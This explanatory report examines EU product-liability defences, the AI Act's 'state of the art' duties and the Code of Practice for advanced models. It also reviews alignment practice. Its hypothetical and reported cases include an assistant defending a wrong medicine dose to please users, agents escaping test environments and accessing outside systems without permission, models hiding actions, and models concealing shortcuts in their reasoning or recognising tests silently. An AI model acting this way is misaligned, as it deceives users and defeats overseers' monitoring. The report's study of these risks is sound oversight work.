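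The court held that the most advanced knowledge counts, whichever industry it comes from. A producer cannot defend itself by citing its own ignorance or the usual practice in its industry. But the knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation. Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the court, contrasted a study in an international English-language journal with one that a researcher in Manchuria had published only locally and in Chinese. A European producer might reasonably have missed the Chinese study. Izquierdo Grau points out that machine translation has since made such excuses harder to defend.

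The Commission lost because it had not shown that British judges would read the Act in the way it feared, and the Act required them to follow the directive. Ten years later, it also lost its case over "reasonably practicable".

For AI, the word "accessible" could matter a great deal. Researchers post many of their findings online within days, so a developer could hardly claim that those were out of reach. If a laboratory found a defect with a method it kept secret, the discovery would not defeat other developers' defences, though it would surely defeat the laboratory's own, since a company cannot credibly say that nobody could discover a defect it had already found.

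The defence depends little on the producer's effort. A producer that ran no tests can rely on it if no test would have revealed the defect, but a diligent producer loses if the relevant knowledge was available somewhere it did not look. The defence also covers only defects that could not have been discovered. A developer that knows its model sometimes deceives users cannot plead that nobody has found a fix, although the lack of a fix would help it considerably under a duty to do what is reasonably practicable.

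### Infected blood

Courts have disagreed about dangers that are well known in general but cannot be detected in a particular item. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), 114 people sued in the High Court in London after catching hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors had known for years that some donated blood carried the infection, but for much of the period no test could show which bags did.

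Mr Justice Burton held that the infected bags of blood were defective. The public was entitled to expect clean blood, since doctors knew of the risk but nobody had told the patients. He also rejected the defence because, in his view, it protects producers from dangers that science has not yet recognised. Once a producer knows that some of its products will be dangerous, it supplies them at its own risk, even if it cannot tell which ones.

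The District Court of Amsterdam had reached the opposite result in February 1999. A patient had caught HIV from a transfusion supplied by Sanquin, the Dutch blood bank foundation. The donor had been infected too recently for the screening test to detect the virus. The judges agreed that the blood was defective but accepted the defence because the blood bank had no practical way of finding the virus in that donation. It was already well known that blood could carry HIV, so Burton would presumably have decided for the patient.

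Germany's Federal Court of Justice had taken a position closer to Burton's in 1995, in a case about an exploding mineral water bottle. It limited the defence to design faults, which excluded a stray faulty item from a sound production line, however hard the fault was to detect. The ruling in C-300/95 does not resolve the disagreement, because it concerned whose knowledge counts, not how precisely a court must describe what had to be discoverable.

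### AI systems as products

The 1985 directive did not mention software. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces it for products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The new directive originally applied to products released "after 9 December", so neither directive covered products released on that day. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap.

The new directive covers software, including AI systems, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The company that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer, as does a company that sells somebody else's system under its own name. Free and open-source software falls outside the directive if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

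Some doubt remains about whether product liability covers chatbots that give bad advice, because EU law also excludes mere information. In 2021 the European Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer might argue that its model's answers are information too, but the argument looks weak when software generates the advice, and weaker still when an AI agent acts on it.

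Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data they do not use for work. The software company whose codebase an AI agent deleted in 2025 could not claim under these rules. The rules also exclude financial loss without injury or damage. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which makes customers bear any losses its AI agent causes. People with such losses have to rely on other national law. The Commission has withdrawn the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier, but Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) reports renewed calls for legislation.

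### What counts as the defect in a misaligned model

Suppose a family uses an AI assistant to keep track of a grandmother's medicines. The assistant records the wrong dose of a heart drug. When her son asks about it, the assistant insists the dose is correct, because its training rewarded answers that users found reassuring. The grandmother falls seriously ill. Experts later find that the assistant defends its errors only after a user has thanked it several times in the same conversation, and no tester had tried that.

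Whether the defence succeeds depends largely on how the court describes the defect:

| Description of the defect | Could anyone have discovered it before release? | Does the defence succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| The model may not do what its developer intends | Yes, researchers have warned of this for years | No |
| The model reassures users when it should admit a mistake | Yes, if researchers have reported this in similar models | Probably not |
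| The model defends a wrong dose after repeated thanks | Perhaps not with any known test | Possibly |

The family would rely on *A v National Blood Authority*. Misalignment is a known danger of AI models, as hepatitis was of donated blood, and the developer sold the model anyway. Izquierdo Grau, writing about an earlier draft of the new directive, similarly argues that unpredictability cannot be an unknown risk because it is inherent in AI. He also argues that self-driving cars are fairly predictable because their decisions are based on data from the whole fleet. This second argument is less convincing for today's large models, whose behaviour also comes from data but regularly surprises the people who trained them.

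Recital 32 in the new directive's preamble also helps the family. According to the recital, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". But a recital only guides the interpretation of the binding articles. This one is about how to judge whether a product is defective, and the defence matters only after a court has found a defect.

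The developer would reply that "misalignment" is too broad a description of the risk. The blood service knew about a particular disease that passed from donor to patient, whereas "AI models may misbehave" is closer to "drugs may have side effects", which every drug company knew before thalidomide. If such general knowledge defeated the defence, no producer could ever use it, and legislators would have achieved nothing by keeping it in 2024.

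The developer could also distinguish the blood and bottle cases on their facts, because each concerned a few bad items among many good ones. Every copy of an AI model is identical, so they all share any flaw, much as every thalidomide tablet carried the same danger. Even under the German ruling, such a flaw would probably count as a design defect, to which the defence can apply.

The middle row of the table seems the most sensible level of description, because it makes the defence depend on whether researchers knew of this kind of failure in this kind of model. The family would then probably win, since developers have known for some time that rewarding users' approval produces models that pander to them. A developer whose model failed in a wholly new way would have a real chance of succeeding with the defence. Each published study of a new failure would narrow the defence for every developer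 that released a model afterwards.

The developer's defence might fail even if the defect is described as narrowly as possible. A few million test conversations would probably reveal even a one-in-a-million failure, unless the model detected that it was being tested. The defence depends on whether anyone *could* have discovered the defect, and the directive does not mention cost. A judge who read "could" literally would find very few rare failures undiscoverable. The Amsterdam judges, who considered what a blood bank could do in practice, would probably allow the defence more often.

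The developer may have a better argument earlier, when the court decides whether the product is defective. Patients had not heard about hepatitis in donated blood, but newspapers often report AI failures. A developer could therefore say that nobody is entitled to expect a faultless model. This publicity weakens the development-risks defence, but it would help the developer argue that the product is not defective. A warning label would not be enough, because under the directive a manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe by listing its dangers. Courts may also expect more from an assistant that manages medicines than from one that writes poems.

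Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026) summarises an argument by Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University that AI products strain the usual test because they exhibit "behavior", whereas traditional products have static conditions that a court can examine. An engineer can show a judge a cracked bottle, but a model's flaw may appear only in some conversations, and repeating the conversation may not reproduce it.

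### Knowledge gained after release

Under the 1985 directive, the state of knowledge was assessed as of the day the product went into circulation. Article 11(1)(e) of the new directive adds the period during which the product remains within the manufacturer's control, which lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply software updates.

Suppose the developer released the medicine assistant in January 2027, researchers published a test in June that revealed its flaw, and the grandmother fell ill in September. The developer might escape liability under the old rule, because only knowledge available in January would count. Under the new rule, the defence would probably fail because the developer could still have corrected the model after the test was published.

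The wording is slightly awkward because it refers to the state of knowledge at release "or" during the period of control, and a developer might argue that it can choose whichever suits it. That reading would make the added words pointless, and recital 52 mentions only the period of control. For a model that runs on the developer's own computers, the defence therefore requires the developer to follow research until it withdraws the model. The position is less clear for a model that customers have downloaded. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and the directive relieves manufacturers of liability when an owner fails to install a security update.

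The directive does not withdraw the development-risks defence for safety-critical AI, although some software vendors claim on their websites that it does. They may be confusing it with the defence in Article 11(1)(c), which lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after release. Article 11(2) removes that defence for software within the manufacturer's control, but a developer can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect.

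A model released before 9 December 2026 stays under the old rules, but a major update could bring it under the new ones. The directive treats a substantially modified product as new, including one modified through an update or its own continued learning.

### Evidence and presumptions

An injured person rarely has access to a developer's test results. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and can require the developer to present technical material in an understandable form.

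Under Article 10, the court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the developer fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
- the damage resulted from an obvious malfunction during ordinary use.

A further presumption is likely to matter most for AI. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or causal link, the claimant only has to show that the defect or link is likely. The family would not have to explain how the assistant works internally. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

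The directive's presumptions also make the development-risks defence harder to use. When a court has presumed a defect without identifying it, the developer can hardly show that nobody could have discovered it. To use the defence, the developer would first have to establish what went wrong inside its own model, which the claimant no longer has to prove and which is often impossible.

The rules could discourage developers from investigating incidents. Michael Celone of MIT and five co-authors argue that analysing an incident gives claimants evidence of a defect, so AI firms produce too few formal records of what went wrong (Legal Theory Blog, *Celone et al. on Architecting Candor*, 2026). Article 9 covers evidence that a developer already has, which may include a new summary of existing material, but not an investigation that it never carried out. Mandatory logging limits the problem, since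 a product without legally required logs is presumed defective.

### National exceptions and late transposition

Countries can still refuse the defence. Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg refused it for every product, and Spain for medicines and food. Article 18 of the new directive lets governments keep existing exceptions if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026.

A government can also introduce a new exception, but only for specific categories of products, in the public interest and no more broadly than necessary. It must normally wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion, which is not binding. A category such as "AI systems that manage medication" looks narrow enough to qualify, but "all AI" might not. Izquierdo Grau considered this option essential for AI but worried that the same flaw could lead to compensation in one country and not in a neighbouring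 one.

Member states must bring their laws into line with the directive by 9 December 2026, and at least Austria will be late. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that consultation on the Austrian bill ended on 12 November, but the government had not yet put it before parliament by 4 December. A directive binds governments and does not by itself create claims against private companies. Until Austria legislates, an Austrian injured by a new AI product would probably have to sue under the old national law.

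### The British wording

Britain has kept the Consumer Protection Act 1987, including the phrase about what a producer of similar products "might be expected" to discover. Its higher courts are no longer bound by C-300/95, so a developer could ask them to read the phrase in its natural sense, which is more lenient. If they agreed, the practices of a few AI laboratories might set the standard.

Many claims about AI would not reach this defence, because it is doubtful whether the Act covers software that reaches the user without a physical medium such as a disc. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) therefore cover whether to widen the definition of "product". According to the law firm Freshfields, they also cover whether the defence, which they call the "state of the art" defence, needs amending for software that producers update over time.

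The Law Commission, which advises Parliament on law reform in England and Wales, opened a consultation on 8 October 2026. Its provisional proposals, in *Product liability*, include treating software and AI systems as products however they are supplied, and presuming a defect where a claimant faces exceptional difficulties of proof. The Commission would keep the existing defences but update them for digital products. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the final report is due late that year. Under the present Act, the relevant knowledge is still what was available on the day the producer supplied the product, even if the producer could have corrected the product remotely for years afterwards.

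## What "state of the art" means in the EU AI Act

The development-risks defence measures a producer against the most advanced knowledge it could have obtained. The EU AI Act of 2024 also ties several duties to the "state of the art", but its list of definitions omits the phrase. The level it sets varies by article. For an AI system that sorts job applications, it means roughly what specialists already accept. For the most powerful general-purpose models, the Code of Practice defines it as the forefront of research.

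The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. The amendments postponed many duties but did not change the wording of the main articles on risk management and model evaluation.

| Provision | Subject | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Article 8(1) | All the requirements for high-risk systems | Providers take into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art" |
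| Article 9(5) | Reducing the risks of high-risk systems | "in as far as technically feasible" |
| Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems | An "appropriate" level, and "as resilient as possible" to errors |
| Article 50(2) | Marking AI-generated content | As far as technically feasible, taking into account cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art |
| Article 51(3) | Which models have systemic risk | Thresholds that "reflect the state of the art" |
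| Article 55(1)(a) | Testing models with systemic risk | Protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art" |
| Article 55(1)(b) | Reducing systemic risk | "assess and mitigate", with no mention of the state of the art |

In Article 51(3), "state of the art" refers to how capable the leading models have become, not to safety. The article lets the Commission adjust the thresholds as those models improve.

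### High-risk systems

Article 8(1) of the Act applies to high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education, essential services and law enforcement. Its phrase "generally acknowledged state of the art" combines the two less demanding German formulas and presumably excludes a method that only a few laboratories have tried. Providers only have to take the state of the art into account, so a company could consider an accepted technique and still reject it for good reasons.

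The Commission came close to defining "state of the art" in a December 2022 draft request to Europe's standards bodies. The draft, quoted in Fraser and Bello y Villarino's *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023), describes a "developed stage of technical capability" based on "consolidated findings of science, technology and experience". This does not necessarily include research that is still experimental. Fraser and Bello y Villarino found the description so vague that it was circular, because it was unclear whether standards should follow the state of the art or determine it.

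Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but only the preamble connects that level to the generally acknowledged state of the art.

Article 9, quoted here as it stood on 27 July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 9*), contains the main duty to reduce risk. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". It must then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and give the system's users the information and training they need. The remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be one that "is judged to be acceptable".

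The article does not specify who makes this judgement. Most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own compliance, so they will usually make it first. They must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds chosen beforehand.

### From "as far as possible" to "technically feasible"

The Commission's first draft, from April 2021, required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. Fraser and Bello y Villarino traced these words to EU law on medical devices, where the Commission had already interpreted them very strictly.

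Medical device manufacturers follow ISO 14971, a risk management standard. Its earlier version treated "as far as possible" much like ALARP, so manufacturers could take the cost of a safeguard into account. The Commission objected in 2010, and the 2012 European edition required manufacturers to reduce every risk "without there being room for economic considerations".

The organisations that certify medical devices complained that nobody knew how far to reduce risk before selling a product. Some consultants advised manufacturers to put their economic analysis in a separate document. Companies that followed this advice still considered cost, but certifiers were less likely to see how it affected their decisions.

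In 2017 the EU's new medical devices regulation limited manufacturers' duty to reduce risks "as far as possible" to reductions that do not worsen the balance between benefit and risk. For example, a manufacturer does not have to make an electrosurgical unit safer by reducing its power until it can no longer cut tissue. The 2021 draft of the AI Act borrowed "as far as possible" but omitted this limit, which suggested that the Commission wanted the strict reading again.

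Fraser and Bello y Villarino called the draft unworkable because it gave developers no point at which to stop adding safeguards. They expected companies to stop at the state of the art, which for medical devices had come to mean something like good industry practice. That would let large technology companies set the level of safety for commercial reasons. In January 2023, Google had announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted to compete with OpenAI. If its rivals had done the same, a standard based on industry practice would have become less strict.

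Fraser and Bello y Villarino acknowledged that the strict wording had some advantages. It might discourage companies from cutting costs whenever the evidence was uncertain, and it seemed to spare engineers from deciding how much a person's rights were worth. But engineers would still have had to stop reducing risk at some point, and would have made that decision without explaining it.

The two researchers suggested ALARP as a compromise because companies could weigh cost openly but would still have to favour safety. They also wanted regulators and the people affected to help decide which risks were acceptable. They thought ALARP suited AI well because AI carries a small chance of very serious harm, and ALARP can require companies to accept costs further out of proportion to the safety benefit as the risk increases.

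ALARP might work well for a hiring tool, since a company can count how often the tool wrongly rejects a qualified applicant. It is less suitable for the most advanced models, because nobody has comparable figures for the chance of a catastrophe.

The legislature did not adopt ALARP. It took "technically feasible" from the European Parliament's draft of June 2023, but left out Parliament's requirement that the remaining risk be "reasonably judged" acceptable. It also left out a proposal to weigh safety measures against the system's benefits. The draft of the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had a sentence limiting Article 9 to risks that a provider can "reasonably" reduce through design, development or technical information, and the legislature adopted that sentence.

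Fraser and Bello y Villarino had warned that "technically feasible" would be practicable only if courts read it together with Parliament's other references to reasonableness. The final text kept the phrase but dropped several of those references. Article 15 also keeps the older wording, requiring systems that continue learning after release to reduce certain feedback loops "as far as possible".

### Whether a provider can plead cost

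Advocate General Mengozzi's test of technical feasibility for workplace safety excluded cost, and Article 50(2) of the AI Act suggests that "technically feasible" excludes it in the Act too. Article 50(2) requires companies to mark AI-generated content as reliably as is technically feasible, but it separately lists "the costs of implementation" as a consideration. Listing costs would be unnecessary if "technically feasible" already allowed for them. Article 9(5) does not list costs as a separate consideration.

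A provider could reply that other parts of Article 9 allow it to consider cost. The article covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" reduce, and calls for "appropriate and targeted" measures. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes reading the Act's references to the state of the art and acceptable residual risk in light of precaution, proportionality and ALARP. A court might well accept that approach, since EU law generally requires burdens to be proportionate.

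A provider would be unwise to rely on cost to refuse a feasible design change once a risk falls within Article 9. Cost looks more useful for arguing that the risk falls outside the article. Article 9 covers only risks that can reasonably be reduced, which also creates a problem for alignment. A company could claim that a dangerous tendency falls outside the article because nobody knows how to remove it, which is a different argument from saying that an unsolved risk is acceptable.

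### Models with systemic risk

Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act. The evaluation includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

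Unlike Article 8(1), this provision omits "generally acknowledged", which suggests a higher standard. But the word "standardised" suggests the opposite, because the newest tests are rarely standardised and a standardised test may be out of date. A provider would have difficulty showing that a two-year-old standard test reflected the state of the art, but might have to explain why last month's best test was not standardised. A sensible provider would run a new test under a fixed, written protocol that other people can repeat.

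The duty to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" in Article 55(1)(b) does not mention the state of the art, and lawyers could draw opposite conclusions from this. The omission may give a provider more freedom to choose its safeguards, since the Act requires advanced methods only for testing. It may also make the duty stricter. A reference to the state of the art can protect a company by letting it argue that it did everything the technology of the day allowed, but Article 55(1)(b) contains no such limit, nor any reference to what is feasible or reasonable.

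"Mitigate" means to make a risk less serious, and the article does not specify by how much. Article 56 partly fills this gap by requiring the measures in codes of practice to be proportionate to the risks. Providers may rely on such a code until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, an official European technical standard for meeting the law. Providers that follow that standard will be presumed to comply with the obligations it covers. A provider that follows neither must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

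The Act does not define "state of the art", so for now much of the meaning of Article 55 depends on the voluntary Code of Practice, whose Safety and Security Chapter defines the term.

### The Code's three levels

The glossary published by the European Commission as part of the Code distinguishes the state of the art from best practice. Best practice consists of the methods that providers of these models accept as best for assessing and reducing systemic risk. The state of the art is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". More innovative methods go beyond the state of the art.

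A provider therefore can't prove that its test is state of the art by showing that every competitor uses it. Under the glossary, such wide use would suggest that the test is not state of the art. The Code avoids the problem that Fraser and Bello y Villarino saw in medical-device regulation, because its standard can rise even if industry practice doesn't improve.

Many of the Code's commitments require "appropriate" measures, which the glossary defines as those "suitable and necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, whether by best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Which of these three levels is required can depend on the risk. Under the first recital, appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

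The glossary's definition does not include cost. EU courts usually consider a measure proportionate if it is suitable, necessary and not excessive in relation to its aim, but the definition contains only the first two conditions. Another recital calls for measures in proportion to the risk. This allows a provider to do less about a small risk, but it doesn't clearly allow the provider to do less because a necessary measure is expensive.

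The Code requires "at least" the state of the art mainly for finding and measuring risks:

- evaluating the model and drawing out its full abilities;
- modelling how harm might occur and estimating how likely it is;
- testing whether safeguards work; and
- writing the company's safety framework, the document that describes how it manages these risks.

The Code requires safeguards only to be appropriate, which includes being "sufficiently robust" against people who try to defeat them. Like Article 55, it explicitly ties testing, but not safeguards, to the state of the art. A provider with excellent tests and weak alignment techniques would satisfy the testing commitments, but would still have to convince the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, that the remaining risk was acceptable.

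The standard also keeps changing after a model's release. If a much better evaluation method appears and undermines the original justification for releasing the model, the provider must update the report it gave the AI Office. It must also review its safety framework at least every 12 months. On request, it must explain why it chose a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative one, so it needs to record its reasons when it makes the choice.

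### Measures 4.1 and 4.2

Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, a provider sets criteria for acceptable risk by dividing each identified risk into tiers based on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must describe capabilities that the model has not reached. If tiers do not suit a risk, the provider may use another criterion, unless the risk is one of the four that the Code specifies, which include loss of control.

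The provider then explains how it will use the tiers and why they ensure that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It applies the tiers with a safety margin, which has to allow for improvements in the model after testing, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that people or the model itself might get round.

A tier may also take account of a model's propensities (its tendencies to behave in certain ways), such as misalignment, but it doesn't have to. A company could define its loss-of-control tiers entirely by whether a model could evade its monitors, without measuring whether it tends to. This is cautious for a very capable model, which the company treats as dangerous however well it behaves, but less cautious for a model just below the tier, whose bad tendencies might not count.

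Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue developing, supplying or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the signatory must take appropriate measures before proceeding. These include adding safeguards, repeating the whole assessment and, where necessary, withholding, restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

Measure 4.2 is stricter than a duty to use the best available techniques. Even a company that has applied every known safeguard must not proceed if it finds the risk unacceptable. The measure has the form of a duty of result, but the required result is a finding that the company makes under its own criteria.

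The AI Office receives a detailed justification and can challenge it. The justification must state the conditions under which it would no longer hold, which gives officials something specific to check. But the Code sets no maximum probability of harm that they could judge it against.

Three groups that campaign on AI policy, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, complained in an open letter that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that they want the EU to be able to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power. Verification would help to catch false test results, but it would help less when a company compares an honestly reported result with a lenient limit.

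### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

The Code requires less work from a provider whose model is no more dangerous than an earlier one. The earlier model, called a safe reference model, must either have gone through the Code's full risk assessment or have reached the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The provider must also know enough about how the earlier model works and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

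A new model qualifies for a particular risk if:

1. the provider foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm;
2. it scores no higher than the reference model on state-of-the-art benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to that risk, apart from negligible differences; and
3. the provider knows of no difference in its abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

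The provider then does not need independent external evaluators for that risk. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the provider also does not have to send the AI Office an updated report every six months or publish a summary. The provider must still decide whether the risks are acceptable under Measures 4.1 and 4.2.

This makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that the provider has already tested thoroughly. It is less convincing as a test of alignment, because a model that scores lower on benchmarks may still be more inclined to deceive its users. The third condition covers such a difference only if the provider knows about it, and a provider that drops its external evaluators is less likely to find out.

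A model released before the Code can also serve as a reference model without having gone through the Code's assessment. If new evidence disqualifies the reference model, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

### Choosing an evaluation

Suppose a company that has signed the Code is about to release a new model and must assess the risk of losing control of it. The figures are hypothetical. The company's safety framework includes a tier for models that, in at least 20% of attempts, can complete a forbidden task without a monitor detecting it. A model that reaches this tier needs stronger monitoring before release.

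The company is considering three tests. The first, which nearly all its competitors use, is a set of 500 written questions about what the model would do in various situations. It takes a day. The second is a more demanding simulation that a research institute published three months ago. Testers first train the model not to hold back, and the model then works on realistic projects and tries to carry out a hidden task. The simulation takes 20 working days, the appropriate period for most evaluations under the Code. The third is the company's unpublished method for detecting from the model's internal activity whether it recognises that it is being tested.

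The questions are best practice because the industry accepts them, but they are not enough under Measure 3.2, which requires at least state-of-the-art evaluations. The company could rely on them alone only if they conclusively ruled out the risk, but a model that recognised the questions could give reassuring answers. An older test might be enough for a model that clearly could not carry out a multi-step task.

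The simulation is probably state of the art, even though no competitor has adopted it. The company has some extra work to do because the simulation is new and the Code also requires evaluations to be reproducible and to predict behaviour outside the test. It could give the AI Office its data and code, or ask an independent team to repeat the experiment. The Code does not list the expense or the 20-day delay as excuses.

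The company does not automatically have to use the third method, which is unpublished and goes further than the others. But if the model's output during the simulation often includes remarks that it seems to be in a test, the results are hard to trust, and an "appropriate" evaluation might also require the third method.

In the simulation, the model succeeds in 42 of 300 attempts, or 14%. The company adds a safety margin of 5 percentage points, which gives 19%, just below the tier. Independent evaluators then repeat the experiment with better tools, like those a determined misuser might use, and the model succeeds in 51 of 300 attempts. That is 17%, or 22% with the margin, so the company has to treat the tier as reached. Under Measure 4.2, it must add the stronger monitoring and reassess the model before releasing it.

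The margin is small. With 300 attempts, chance could make a measured rate of 17% wrong by about 4 points in either direction. That leaves little allowance for a model that performed below its ability in testing or for safeguards that fail later. But if the company had set the tier at 30%, the same results would have allowed it to release the model without the stronger monitoring. The Code requires the measurement to be state of the art, but the company chooses the limit and has to justify it.

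A company that hadn't signed the Code might instead defend the questions as a standardised protocol under Article 55(1)(a), but it would still have to show that they reflected the state of the art. A firm that built a high-risk hiring tool on the model could probably ignore the simulation, since a three-month-old method is unlikely to be "generally acknowledged".

### Enforcement since August 2026

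Providers of general-purpose models have had to comply with the Act since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, examine models and order corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, but describes technical discussions with providers as its "first tool of choice".

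Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Courts will probably have few chances to interpret "generally acknowledged" or "technically feasible" under the Act before then.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. It adds that the requests to providers of models with systemic risk included extra questions about Article 55.

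Two incidents from the summer have since become the main test of the rules. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* records a special meeting of the Act's expert advisers on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents.

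Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests to leading providers covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. In November the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

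The Commission had still not opened formal proceedings by 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to investigate both companies and could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. There are no reports yet of a general-purpose model provider being fined under the Act.

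The companies' strongest defence may concern the Act's scope rather than the state of the art. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act exempts research, and its definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. But Article 55(1)(b) expressly covers systemic risks from "the development" of models. The Commission's position therefore looks stronger if the company released the model, whether before or after the incident, than if it never did.

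If the Commission gets past that objection, the first dispute over whether a provider's techniques were adequate may be more about containment than alignment. The Code treats a model as a possible insider threat and lists isolated computing environments among the safeguards against its escape. It is much easier for officials to check whether a test environment was connected to the internet than whether the best available training would have stopped the model from using the connection.

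## Finding out what the state of the art in alignment is

An official can look up how cleanly a furnace can run in the EU's reference document for the industry that uses it. Nobody has compiled such a document for alignment. As of December 2026, an inspector or expert witness has to work from company reports, tests by a few outside bodies and investigations of incidents. The companies wrote most of this material and decided what to publish.

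Developers have five main measures. They train a model to follow a written specification, test it for misbehaviour, examine its internal workings, monitor it while it works, and release it in stages.

### Training and testing

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a long description of how their models should behave, and train the models to follow it. OpenAI and Apollo Research used this kind of method to greatly reduce scheming in tests, training a model to reason about written rules against deception before it acted. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about future ones.

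The incidents of 2026 support the worry. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists the company's reports on unintended actions its models took during tests and in everyday use by staff.

Training can also hide a problem instead of removing it. A model that takes a shortcut to a high score often mentions the shortcut in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning. According to figures from Google's full safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions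 rose by 26% during the run, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, open mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably the cause. The run was small and did not contribute to any product, and the exact figures may not apply to larger models. But an inspector who judged this model by its written reasoning would have thought it was improving.

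Testing for misbehaviour is now a normal part of a major model release. Google's full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), assesses loss of control, cheating and overreach, and covers testing by outsiders. According to Dragan and Popa, the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, but in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

The main limit of testing is that a model may detect that it is being tested. A serious test can also be dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, gave agents internet access during a cybersecurity evaluation, and in a few runs they acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring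 and reconsidered how it designs tests. It resumed most of its testing around the end of September.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to find out what a model is computing, regardless of what it writes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) describes a method that turns a model's internal state into readable text. One copy of the model converts a set of internal numbers into a description, and another copy tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers match the originals.

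Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Reading the model's output would have missed these cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the tool to AI agents trying to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and these agents did better than agents using other methods.

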